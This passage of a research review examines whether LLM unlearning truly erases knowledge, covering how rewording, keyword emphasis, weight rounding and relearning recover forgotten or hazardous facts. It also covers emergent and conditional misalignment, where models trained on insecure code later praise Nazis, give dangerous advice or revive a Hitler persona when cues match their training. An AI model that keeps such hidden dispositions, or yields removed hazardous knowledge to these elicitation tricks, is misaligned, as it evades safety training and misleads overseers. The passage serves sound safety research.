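Dividing the sum of the weighted shares (about 0.86) by the sum of the weights (4.25) gives a score of 0.20. Including the layers omitted from the table raises it to 0.209. At layer 15, activations from the retrained model cut the typical probability of an answer token to 18% of its original value, while activations from the unlearned model cut it only to 65%, so most of the fact survived.

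The logit lens gave the same example a score of 0.801, close to full erasure. Unlearning had apparently shifted the activations into a form that the output layer couldn't decode directly but that the original model's remaining layers could still turn into the right answer. This is stronger evidence than any probe provides that decodable knowledge can still be usable, because the layers that use it belong to an ordinary model and weren't trained for the test.

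Lee and colleagues tested the score on 30 models trained on the forget set and 30 that were not. When one model was picked at random from each group, the score ranked the two correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the logit lens and 64.8% for CKA, the similarity measure used to study system prompts. A threshold of 0.77 separated the two groups best. They then compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-1B, each with the settings that did best on measures of forgetting, privacy and general ability.

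| Method | What it trains towards | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | earlier predictions with the true answer suppressed | 0.871 |
| AltPO | a plausible false answer | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | a lower probability for the true answer | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | "I don't know" over the true answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | a random activation | 0.667 |
| NPO | a lower probability for the true answer | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | a lower probability for the true answer | 0.515 |
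| IdkNLL | "I don't know" | 0.251 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO pass the threshold, but the ranking depends on the settings. When the researchers took the depth score into account in choosing settings, NPO used a higher learning rate and its score rose by 0.199, which would put it level with AltPO. Depth also varied between facts. In one IdkNLL model, yes-or-no questions scored 0.624 and every other type scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly negates a yes or a no but has no connection to a person's name or a book title.

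A high score doesn't guarantee erasure. If an unlearning method scrambles the activations, the original model's layers may fail to decode them even though another decoder could. That may be why RMU scores higher than NPO even though generative probes can still extract knowledge from it. The score was also measured on invented facts that a small model had recently learned, and hazardous knowledge from thousands of pre-training documents may be harder to remove. Where no retrained model is available, transplants from the unlearned models can still rank methods. Their ranking of 150 unlearned models was almost identical to the full score's (rank correlation 0.994), but the numbers have no fixed meaning without the retrained model.

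*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows why the baseline matters, using image classifiers. The researchers took features of a forgotten class from the original model, amplified them and inserted them into the unlearned model. With most of the 12 unlearning methods they tested, the model recognised the class again. But so did a model retrained without that class, starting from a general pre-trained checkpoint. On one dataset, its accuracy on the class rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%. The researchers attribute this to features that survive from pre-training. The inserted features could also have supplied the answer themselves, and it's hard to tell which explanation is right without a control like Lee and colleagues'.

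### How the question loses its connection to the answer

If much of the knowledge survives, something must stop it from reaching the output. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in the words of the question. Their tool, UNPACT, deletes one token x_i at a time and measures the effect on the model's answer y:

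C(x_i) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without x_i)

averaged over the tokens of the answer. The tokens with the largest positive values are the keywords that support it. The researchers compared keywords before and after unlearning, using six methods and three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

When the models could still answer a question about news articles, the keywords stayed similar in 69.6% of cases, compared with 35.4% when they now got it wrong. For questions about the Harry Potter books, the figures were 49.6% and 28.2%. The gap was much smaller on WMDP, at 24.3% and 18.0%, perhaps because the models depend less on the keywords when they are given answer options.

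Zhang, Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on these words, but their test doesn't measure attention weights. Deleting a word may matter less after unlearning because attention heads read less from it, or because later layers respond less to the heads' output. The researchers also identified keywords separately for each model's own answer. One model changed its answer about a pay rise for nurses from 6.5% to 7%, and a different answer may depend on different words. The shift in keywords could therefore be a result of forgetting rather than its cause.

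Restoring the connection provides better evidence. Emphasising the original keywords in the prompt brought back many of the lost answers without any change to the weights, so at least those answers were still in the model. This is also causal evidence that access had failed, but it doesn't identify which layers were responsible.

### Which methods reach deeper, and what they cost

The drawbacks are easiest to compare on hazardous knowledge. Kim and colleagues applied six methods to Zephyr-7B, training it on biology documents and testing it on the WMDP questions, which were written separately.

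| Method | Hazardous biology accuracy | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.7% | 58.9% |
| GradDiff | 49.8% | 48.2% |
| NPO | 50.2% | 48.4% |
| SimNPO | 46.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| LUNAR | 55.3% | 52.7% |
| TULIP | 37.0% | 52.8% |

Prompt-based unlearning erases no knowledge, but it does little harm to other abilities and suits a business that has no access to the weights. IdkNLL also mainly suppresses knowledge, since it leaves almost every kind of fact intact inside the model. LUNAR is designed to replace the answer with a refusal, and in this test it left the most hazardous knowledge accessible.

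Gradient ascent and GradDiff also mostly suppress knowledge, and they do the most damage to the model's general abilities. In Das and Roy's comparison, gradient ascent lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score from 67.4% to 56.8%. Its perplexity on ordinary text, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next word, rose from 8.4 to 14.9. Zhang, Qian and colleagues trace such damage to a loss that penalises every token in the forget set, including common words like "get" and "did". When training went too far, their models produced nonsense unrelated to any part of the prompt.

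NPO, SimNPO, IdkDPO and RMU fall in between, removing part of what the original model could use. How much they remove depends on how hard the developer trains. Among the methods with a depth score, AltPO has the strongest case for deep unlearning, because it also ranked first when Lee and colleagues combined depth with forgetting, privacy and general ability. UNDIAL scored higher on depth alone but did very badly on privacy, because tests that try to detect whether a model trained on particular text gave very different results for the UNDIAL model and the retrained one.

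TULIP and LOCUS target the layers where knowledge forms, and both reduced general ability less for the forgetting they achieved. LOCUS kept 95.8% of Qwen3-8B's general performance, compared with 87.4% for gradient ascent at a similar level of forgetting. But Lee and colleagues' comparison included neither method, so the evidence on how deeply they remove knowledge is less direct. For LOCUS, it comes mainly from probes, and further training restored much of the lost accuracy. For TULIP, it comes mainly from how closely its answers match a retrained model's, which was inconsistent. With the largest forget set in Llama-3.2-3B, LUNAR's answers were a closer match. In Llama-3.1-8B, rounding the weights to 4 bits after TULIP cut the match score from 0.89 to 0.30 but barely changed general ability, which suggests that some of the knowledge was still there.

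## What brings unlearned knowledge back: rewording, context or retraining?

An unlearned answer can return in three ways. Someone can ask for it differently (a form of elicitation), put the missing knowledge in the prompt (in-context reintroduction), or train the model further until the answer comes back (relearning).

Suppose a model has unlearned where a fictitious author was born. If a user rewords the question and the model names the right city, it either still held the fact or made a lucky guess. If the user first pastes in the author's biography, the model can read the answer there, so a correct answer is no evidence that it kept the fact. If someone fine-tunes the model on other authors' biographies and it then names the city, the fact probably survived in the weights, because the new data didn't contain it.

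### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, describe reintroduction as teaching a model, through its context, something it has unlearned or never knew. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and x a request about the removed knowledge, reintroduction succeeds when

M̂(context + x) ≈ M(x)

In the paper's example, animals are combinations of simpler concepts. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. A developer who makes the model unlearn tigers keeps "cat", "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for other animals. If a user then defines a tiger in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers again. Removing the simpler concepts too would damage its answers about zebras. Hazardous knowledge poses the same problem, since much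 of it follows from ordinary knowledge, such as school chemistry, that the developer wants to keep.

Better unlearning would not stop knowledge from being reintroduced through context. At best, unlearning leaves a model as if it had never trained on tigers, and such a model could follow the definition equally well. Successful reintroduction is therefore not evidence of leftover knowledge. Unlearning alone cannot ensure that a model never helps with a topic, because the developer must also control what enters its context.

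Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter requests and replies, though they expect filters to be imperfect too. They also consider teaching the model that certain topics are off limits, as safety fine-tuning does, but users might get around this by splitting a forbidden request into parts that look harmless.

The paper contains no experiments, and its argument is weaker the more information the user has to supply. Someone who already has complete instructions gains little from a model that repeats them. The greater concern is that a user could give a short description and the model could work out the rest. This has probably become more serious as models have improved at reasoning. The paper excludes privacy, and its argument doesn't apply there, because a person who asks a company to delete their data usually wants the model to stop storing it, not to lose the ability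 to read it when someone supplies it.

### Which methods give way to rewording?

Elicitation tests whether a model still has the knowledge after unlearning, and the result depends heavily on the unlearning method. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight methods on the WMDP biology questions, using models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They rephrased the questions, translated them or added irrelevant text.

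The clearest failure was ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). The original Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the questions correctly, and the ELM version averaged about 30% across the reworded questions. But adding one kind of irrelevant text to the prompt raised its accuracy to 57.3%, which restored 78% of the original model's advantage over guessing. The added text also made linear probes more accurate, so it changed how the model processed the question, not just how it worded the reply. Perhaps ELM had taught the model to suppress its knowledge when a question resembled the training material, and the added text disguised the resemblance.

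Only 40% of the RMU model's replies were one of the four answer letters, and about 40% of those were correct. To test whether bad formatting was hiding right answers, Jang and colleagues ignored the replies and took whichever of the four letters had the highest output score. Overall accuracy was similar, so few right answers had been lost to bad formatting. The questions that still received a valid letter may have been the ones that unlearning affected least.

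Rewording hardly improved accuracy after unlearning with RMU, PB&J or representation rerouting, all of which preserved general ability. The other four methods also resisted rewording, but their models scored lower on general knowledge, so some of this resistance may have come from a broader loss of ability. Even for RMU, resistance to prompts doesn't prove erasure, because Reisizadeh and colleagues extracted a lot of knowledge by training new output layers on its activations.

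### Emphasising the original keywords

Zhang and colleagues recovered much more in the keyword experiment from the previous section, sometimes even after RMU. The table gives the percentage of lost answers they recovered.

| Unlearning method | News | Harry Potter books | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with training on retained data | 27.7 | 42.9 | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other outputs | 38.7 | 22.5 | 49.3 |
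| NPO, with training on retained data | 73.1 | 26.5 | 48.6 |
| NPO, with a penalty for changing other outputs | 69.2 | 28.2 | 39.6 |
| Task vector | 83.3 | 50.0 | 65.2 |
| RMU | 9.5 | 14.3 | 63.4 |

(A task vector is the weight change produced by extra training on the forget set. Subtracting it from the original weights is meant to remove the knowledge.)

The keywords came mostly from the question, so they did not supply the answer. But the researchers used the original model to choose them and tried several combinations, and each combination gave the unlearned model another chance to answer correctly. On a question with four options, three independent guesses include the right answer 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), more than the 54% average in the last column. The model's successive answers are not independent, so this calculation doesn't show how many recoveries were luck, but it does show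 that the biology figures need a control, such as the same search on a model that never learned the facts.

RMU's results add to this suspicion. RMU appeared to lose most of its effect when the model chose from four options, but very little when the model wrote the answer itself. Jang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, but without this search over keywords, and found that rewording barely affected RMU.

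Luck is a less likely explanation for the news and book questions, where the model had to produce the answer. Emphasising keywords recovered about half of the lost news answers and 31% of the lost book answers on average. Sampling several replies to the original question also gives the model extra chances, but it recovered only 34% and 15%. The model's own layers could therefore still use at least some of the forgotten knowledge.

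### Questions that need the fact as a step

A user may be able to recover a forgotten fact without asking for it directly. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of multi-step questions that depend on a forgotten fact without stating it. For example, a model that has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France might be asked on which continent he held citizenship. The benchmark covers six kinds of inference, including chaining two facts, eliminating alternatives and recognising that two names refer to the same thing.

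The effect of unlearning varied across these kinds of question. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting a task vector cut accuracy by 63.5% on chained questions, but by only 27.6% on questions that required reasoning backwards from an event that had not happened. A test that uses only direct or chained questions can therefore overestimate how much knowledge a method has removed.

The researchers then tried to recover lost answers by sampling several replies, emphasising keywords or rounding the weights to lower precision. Testing these three techniques on six unlearning methods and three models gave 54 comparisons between direct and multi-step questions. Recovery was higher for multi-step questions in 40 comparisons, lower in 12 and equal in two. For instance, after Llama was unlearned with gradient ascent, sampling recovered 42.4% of direct answers and 56.3% of multi-step ones. The main exception was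 a method that unlearns by shifting attention away from important words. When it was used on Llama, all three techniques recovered a larger share of direct answers than of multi-step ones.

Qian and colleagues suggest that unlearning suppresses direct recall but leaves the network of related facts intact. That is plausible, but some multi-step answers are also easier to guess. For example, there are far fewer continents than countries, and a model may guess Europe from a French-sounding name alone. A model can also fail a multi-step question because it has lost the second step. Recovering the answer is then weak evidence about the fact the developer wanted to remove.

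Rounding the weights gives cleaner evidence because it adds no information about the facts and doesn't change the question. If unlearning moved a weight by less than the gap between two rounded values, rounding can cancel the change. In Llama, rounding recovered 85.7% of the direct answers lost after gradient ascent and 82.3% of those lost after NPO. It recovered only 4.0% after PALU, which targets the first tokens of the answer, but PALU also halved the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks.

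### Steering-based and weight-based removal on one task

These unlearning methods all changed the weights, but steering can also suppress knowledge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, using Gemma 2 2B and the WMDP cybersecurity questions. To steer the model, they used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature related to cyber threats, then subtracted a multiple of its direction from the activations at layer 3.

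Their weight-based method, SSPU, is a more selective version of RMU that builds the random target vector only from directions that have little to do with the forgotten topic. It also adds a penalty to the training objective,

λ‖(I − UUᵀ)δ‖²

where δ is the change in the weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the features most related to the topic. The penalty is zero when the whole change lies within those directions, so it discourages training from altering anything else.

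The researchers rewrote each question using four types of jailbreak and measured accuracy again. MMLU scores measure general knowledge, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, measure mathematics.

| Method | Original questions | Reworded questions | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 37.59% | not tested | 56.83% | 43.75% |
| Steering | 29.94% | 33–42% | 35.79% | 0% |
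| RMU | 27.13% | 2.83 points above SSPU | 56.00% | 39.80% |
| SSPU | 23.91% | at most 25% | 55.55% | 42.08% |

Accuracy under steering rose with every type of rewording, while accuracy under SSPU stayed at or below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy under RMU, another weight-based method, also came close to 25%. Steering was therefore easier to get around, and it also did more damage to the model's other abilities.

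However, the top of the range for steering is above the original model's score on the plain questions, so rewording may have made some questions easier. Testing the original model on the reworded questions would show by how much. The original model also scored only 12.6 points above guessing, which left little knowledge to remove or recover.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface either. The steering method acted on one feature, while SSPU used 1,024 features and trained the model. A reworded question might express the topic through features that the single vector missed. Trained steering that used as many features might resist rewording better, just as the trained adapters of Adila and colleagues imitated fine-tuning more closely than fixed vectors did. These results are good evidence against steering with a single vector, but not against steering in general.

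### When prompts fail and retraining succeeds

Prompting can also fail to recover knowledge for reasons unrelated to erasure. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B unlearn research abstracts and code in 100 successive rounds, then tried several ways to recover the material.

| Model or recovery attempt | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
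| Original model | 78.90% |
| After unlearning | 0.00% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 0.00% |
| Five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Rewording | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak | 0.03% |
| Relearning | 78.21% |

Prompting failed here because gradient ascent had broken the whole model, not just its knowledge of the forget set. In a similar run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on material the model should have kept fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and its GSM8K score fell from 39.6% to zero. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can only retrieve knowledge if the model still works. ELM had left a working model, so a different prompt could still retrieve the knowledge. No prompt could get a useful answer from Yi-6B about anything, and examples of the forgotten material didn't help because the model could no longer use them. Relearning succeeded because it changed the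 weights and repaired the model.

The same reasoning may explain why rounding the weights did nothing here but recovered most answers in the experiments by Qian and colleagues. Rounding can cancel small weight changes, but 100 rounds of unlearning had probably moved the weights too far for that.

Xu and colleagues also varied the data used for relearning. The first column below gives the amount of data as a percentage of the forget set's size, and the others give forget-set accuracy after training on each type of data.

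| Amount of data | Forget set | Retained material | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.77% | 11.24% | 6.48% |
| 60% | 77.13% | 45.24% | 38.83% |
| 100% | 79.20% | 75.86% | 65.66% |

Relearning from the forget set gives the model the missing material again, so its success doesn't show that the model had kept any of it. Speed is better evidence, because an unlearned model that recovers in fewer steps than an untrained model needs to learn the material has probably kept something useful. Under the same protocol, relearning also raised accuracy from 27.4% to 79.1% after UNDIAL and from 19.8% to 75.9% after AltPO, two methods with high depth scores in the previous section. If the relearning data included the forgotten text, these results don't contradict the depth scores, because a model that had never seen the text could learn it too.

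Recovery from unrelated data seems to be stronger evidence because those data did not contain the forgotten abstracts and code, but some of the rise to 65.66% may still reflect a general ability to predict text rather than a memory of these documents. Any competent language model can predict much of an abstract or a computer program. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with a model that never trained on the forget set but went through the same collapse and repair, and that comparison is missing.

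More aggressive unlearning can prevent recovery, but it also damages knowledge the model is meant to keep. When the researchers raised the learning rate fivefold, relearning from the whole forget set brought accuracy back only to 2.1%, but accuracy on the retained material was just 1.8%. WAGLE, a more selective method that changes only the most influential weights, did better. It cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning from unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on retained material fell from 65.5% to 51.4%, still a considerable loss. Relearning from unrelated data was also an easier test than relearning from the forget set, a tenth of which had been enough to restore performance in the main experiments.

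### Relearning from data that doesn't contain the answer

Benign relearning is researchers' term for a model recovering forgotten knowledge after training on harmless data that doesn't contain it. Earlier work had attributed this to the data sharing a topic with the forgotten knowledge. On that view, training a model on facts about Harry Potter would help bring back forgotten passages from the books.

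Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two problems with the evidence that training on related topics brings back more unlearned knowledge. The earlier benchmark trained on datasets of different sizes for the same number of passes, so larger datasets gave the model more weight updates. It also measured recovery only at the end of training, although recovery sometimes peaked earlier. When the researchers equalised the number of updates and took the best result from each run, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text worked about as well as related material. However, this test scored how closely a reply's wording matched the original model's, so training that merely restored fluent sentences could also have raised the score.

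Their main experiment avoids this problem by counting a reply as correct only if it contains an author's exact full name. They used the fictitious authors in TOFU and made Llama-2-7B unlearn ten of them. The target questions gave details such as an author's place and date of birth and asked for the author's full name. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of two datasets. The first contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, so it had the same sentence form as the target questions but none of the answers.

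They measured the similarity of two sentences as

1 − d / L

where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other and L is the length of the longer one. Average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the questions about other authors' names and 0.23 for the questions about the forgotten authors.

After all three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB), training on the dataset with the same sentence form restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form dataset restored names within a few updates, while the questions restored none even after many. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other two methods, but training on the same sentence form restored them completely.

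This is some of the best evidence that knowledge can survive unlearning. The successful dataset did not contain the missing names, and a model is very unlikely to guess an invented author's full name. The questions about the forgotten authors did contain those names, yet they were less effective. The results suggest that unlearning had partly blocked a form of reply, such as a sentence that begins with an author's full name, and that training on the same form removed the block. The researchers' measurements support this explanation. In the unlearned model, sentences with the same form had activations closer to those of the target questions, and training on them changed the weights in directions more like those from training on the targets.

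Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning, so that the method can't succeed by suppressing just one form. In their experiments, this reduced benign relearning, made forgetting faster and did less harm to the model's other abilities.

### When a model can't use what it reads

Unlearning can also remove too much. A model that had never learned about an author could still answer questions from a biography in the prompt, so a successfully unlearned model should be able to as well. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested this on TOFU with six unlearning methods, using Gemma-2B and Qwen3-8B. They asked each question once on its own and once with the answer in the prompt.

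Gemma's ability to use an answer supplied in the prompt fell by between 15.5% and 100%, depending on the unlearning method. In one example, the prompt stated that the geology author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. The model answered that she grew up in Tokyo after unlearning with NPO, and produced repeated fragments of nonsense after RMU.

Unlike the collapsed Yi-6B, the RMU model could still do other tasks, and it scored about as high as the NPO model on general ability. RMU probably scrambles activations for text about the forgotten subject, whether in a question or in a supplied biography. This is further evidence that RMU blocks processing of a subject as well as, or instead of, erasing stored facts.

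Whether this is a fault depends on why the knowledge is being removed. Peng and colleagues focus on harmless but protected material, such as personal records that a company must delete but a user may legitimately supply later. For hazardous knowledge, the same effect could partly prevent the reintroduction that worried Shumailov and colleagues. But these tests used straightforward contexts, and someone determined to reintroduce the knowledge might find a description that RMU doesn't disrupt.

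The proposed fix, context-aware unlearning, adds a third term to the usual objective. For a forgotten question q and a context c that contains its answer, training minimises

−λ_f L(forget) + λ_r L(retain) + λ_c KL(p_new(· | q, c) ‖ p_old(· | q, c))

The first term raises the loss on the forget set and the second preserves other abilities, as in GradDiff. Other methods use their own versions of these two terms. In the third, p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to possible replies when given the context. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. When the fact is in the prompt, the model therefore learns to respond as it did before unlearning, while the first term still discourages recall from memory.

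A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Each cell shows the score before and after the researchers added the third term.

| Model and method | Answer not in the prompt | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
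| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

General ability changed by at most 0.03. In an example with RMU, the modified model also answered correctly when the context paraphrased the fact or required simple reasoning to infer it. Scores were lower when irrelevant or contradictory text surrounded the fact, but still higher than without the third term.

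The fix could also make it easier to recover any stored traces of the knowledge through rewording or relearning. The unlearned model has to keep many of the components that process a fact so that it can use the fact from the prompt as the original model did. NPO's scores rose slightly when the answer was not in the prompt, which is consistent with this, but the rise could also come from the balance between the terms.

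### What each kind of recovery needs as a control

Most of these experiments don't include a model that never learned the fact for comparison. A failed recovery attempt is informative only if the unlearned model can still answer ordinary questions, which also needs to be checked.

| Recovery route | What success proves | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording or emphasising keywords | the model still holds the fact and its own layers can use it | the same prompts and number of attempts on a model that never learned the fact |
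| Multi-step questions | the answer is still reachable by inference, though perhaps not through the forgotten fact | a model that never learned the fact, to measure guessing, and a separate test of each step |
| Rounding the weights | a small weight change was suppressing the fact | the same rounding on a model that never learned the fact |
| Supplying the fact in the prompt | the model can use what it reads, whether or not it ever stored the fact | a model that never learned the fact, which should do equally well |
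| Relearning from the forget set | the model can learn the fact again | the speed at which a model that never learned the fact acquires it from the same data |
| Relearning from other data | the fact survived in the weights, if the data neither state nor imply it | the same training on a model that never learned the fact, scored on details it could not guess |

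## Why does behaviour removed by training return under some prompts?

Unlearned facts can return when someone rewords a question, and misbehaviour that training seemed to prevent or remove can return in much the same way. Most of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. When asked about subjects other than code, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. A common test for emergent misalignment consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A language model scores the answers, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but conflicts badly with human values.

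A model can pass a safety test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) use the term for misbehaviour that appears only with such prompts. The training has changed the weights, but the prompt determines whether the change affects the answer.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on flawed data without teaching it the flaw. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when the model is deployed.

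*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with a system prompt telling the model to speak Spanish, the model after training answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish, in ordinary lower-case text.

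The same method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code under a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious. When tested without the prompt, these models gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained on the same code without it. They still wrote insecure code, which the prompt had not mentioned.

### Why the prompt changes what the weights learn

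Fine-tuning changes the weights most where the model finds the approved response unlikely. If s is the added instruction, training minimises

ℓ = −log p(y | s, x)

instead of −log p(y | x). Suppose that a model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 and in capitals with probability 0.01, and treat the two as independent. The Spanish contributes 4.6 to the loss and the capitals another 4.6. An instruction to speak Spanish might raise the first probability to 0.9, which cuts its contribution to 0.1. Almost all the remaining loss comes from the capitals, so that is mostly what the weights learn.

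Several results support this explanation. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo prompt, worded like a successful one but with no mention of flawed code, gave no protection. They also taught Qwen2.5-7B to associate invented personas with capital letters or Spanish. A prompt that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. Wichers and colleagues, who introduced the method at the same time in a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training gave better protection against it afterwards.

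In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious replies and measured how strongly each training example pushed the activations along the persona vector for "evil". Inoculation prompts lowered the loss and brought this push close to zero, with an average cosine similarity of 0.002, compared with 0.015 under neutral prompts. The finished model's score for evil fell from about 92 out of 100 to 32. Random sentences and neutral instructions preserved at least 95% of the trait, so the effect depended on the prompt's meaning.

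But inoculation still worked when Grant and colleagues removed the part of the signal along this one direction during training, so the push along it can't be the whole explanation.

They also compared inoculation with preventative steering, which adds the evil vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. (Drake and Eberstadt, whose models became more misaligned, had steered in the opposite direction.) At matched settings, the two methods protected a fresh model about equally well. When a model that was already malicious was trained further, preventative steering lowered its final evil score by 61 points compared with training without steering, while inoculation changed the score by less than one point. Steering reversed training's push along the evil direction, whereas the prompt mostly cancelled it. The two methods therefore affected training differently, even though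 both supplied the unwanted trait in advance.

Inoculation may also work in a less reassuring way, by letting the model learn the behaviour in full but tie it to the prompt. If every training example contains the instruction, a weight change that produces the behaviour only when the instruction is present reduces the loss as much as a general change does. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Riché and Warncke attribute part of inoculation's effect to this kind of conditioning, which any fixed training prompt can cause. Grant and colleagues also found some conditioning. Their defences did not remove all of the evil, but most of what remained disappeared when they tested the model under a different system prompt from the one used in training.

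### Three interventions that pass the usual tests

Dubiński and colleagues studied inoculation and two simpler interventions: mixing harmless data into the harmful training set and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards. All three reduced misaligned answers to the standard questions, often to zero. The researchers then changed the questions or system prompts to resemble the training data.

| Training | Model | Cue added to the test | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
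|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | code-like answer format | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | code-like answer format | at most 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | code-like answer format | near 0% | 0.41% |
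| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4.1 | classroom framing | near 0% | 7.1% |

The misbehaviour was as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment. A model trained on poisonous recipes could give harmful advice about boredom on a fishing trip. The cue therefore seems to bring back a general disposition, not just the narrow habit in the training data.

The evidence against later harmless training is the weakest of the three, since only 0.41% remained. But Dubiński and colleagues also cite an experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Safety training with chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in tests where the model acted as an agent.

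The researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 by training it on insecure code with the "malicious" system prompt. Misaligned answers returned under that prompt and under harmless instructions to be honest or seek the truth. In another experiment, they inoculated GPT-4.1 against a Hitler persona with an instruction about role play. Without inoculation, models trained on the persona's answers claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs, but restoring the instruction raised it to nearly 100%. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning brought the persona back at substantial rates.

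These triggers are hard to predict. With the first inoculation prompt, the same innocuous role-play instruction had no effect in some training runs and produced the persona 90% of the time in others. Training with a second inoculation prompt for the same persona produced a model that showed the persona only in response to close paraphrases of that prompt.

Weight edits can likewise leave a behaviour accessible through prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model whose weights had been edited to suppress misalignment became misaligned again under a prompt resembling an inoculation prompt. The experiment tested only one strength.

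### Obedience or stored behaviour?

A model that behaves maliciously when its system prompt tells it to may simply be following instructions. To test this, researchers can give the same prompts to a control, an otherwise identical model that never had the harmful training. If a prompt produces 40% misaligned answers in both models, this shows that they are following instructions. If it produces 40% in the harmfully trained model and none in the control, the harmful training must have changed the weights in a way that the prompt brings out.

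Dubiński and colleagues ran this control and found that their harmless system prompts caused no misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a copy trained on secure code. For a later experiment on false answers to trivia questions, they chose an inoculation prompt that produced no misaligned answers in two untrained models. After training, the same prompt produced misaligned answers up to 18.4% of the time.

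A second comparison, with models that received the harmful training without inoculation, shows whether inoculation created the trigger. In the Hitler experiment, the inoculation prompt lowered the persona's rate from 31% to zero in these models but raised it to nearly 100% in inoculated ones, so inoculation clearly created that trigger. The innocuous role-play instruction differs because it also raised the rate in models without inoculation, from 31% to 69%.

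Even with an untrained control, misbehaviour under an openly malicious prompt is harder to interpret than misbehaviour under a harmless one. Harmful fine-tuning may weaken refusal, so that the model obeys malicious instructions it would once have resisted. In that case, training has stored a weaker tendency to refuse rather than a persona. A harmless prompt contains no malicious instructions, so misbehaviour under it is better evidence that training stored a disposition to misbehave.

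### Which prompts bring the behaviour back?

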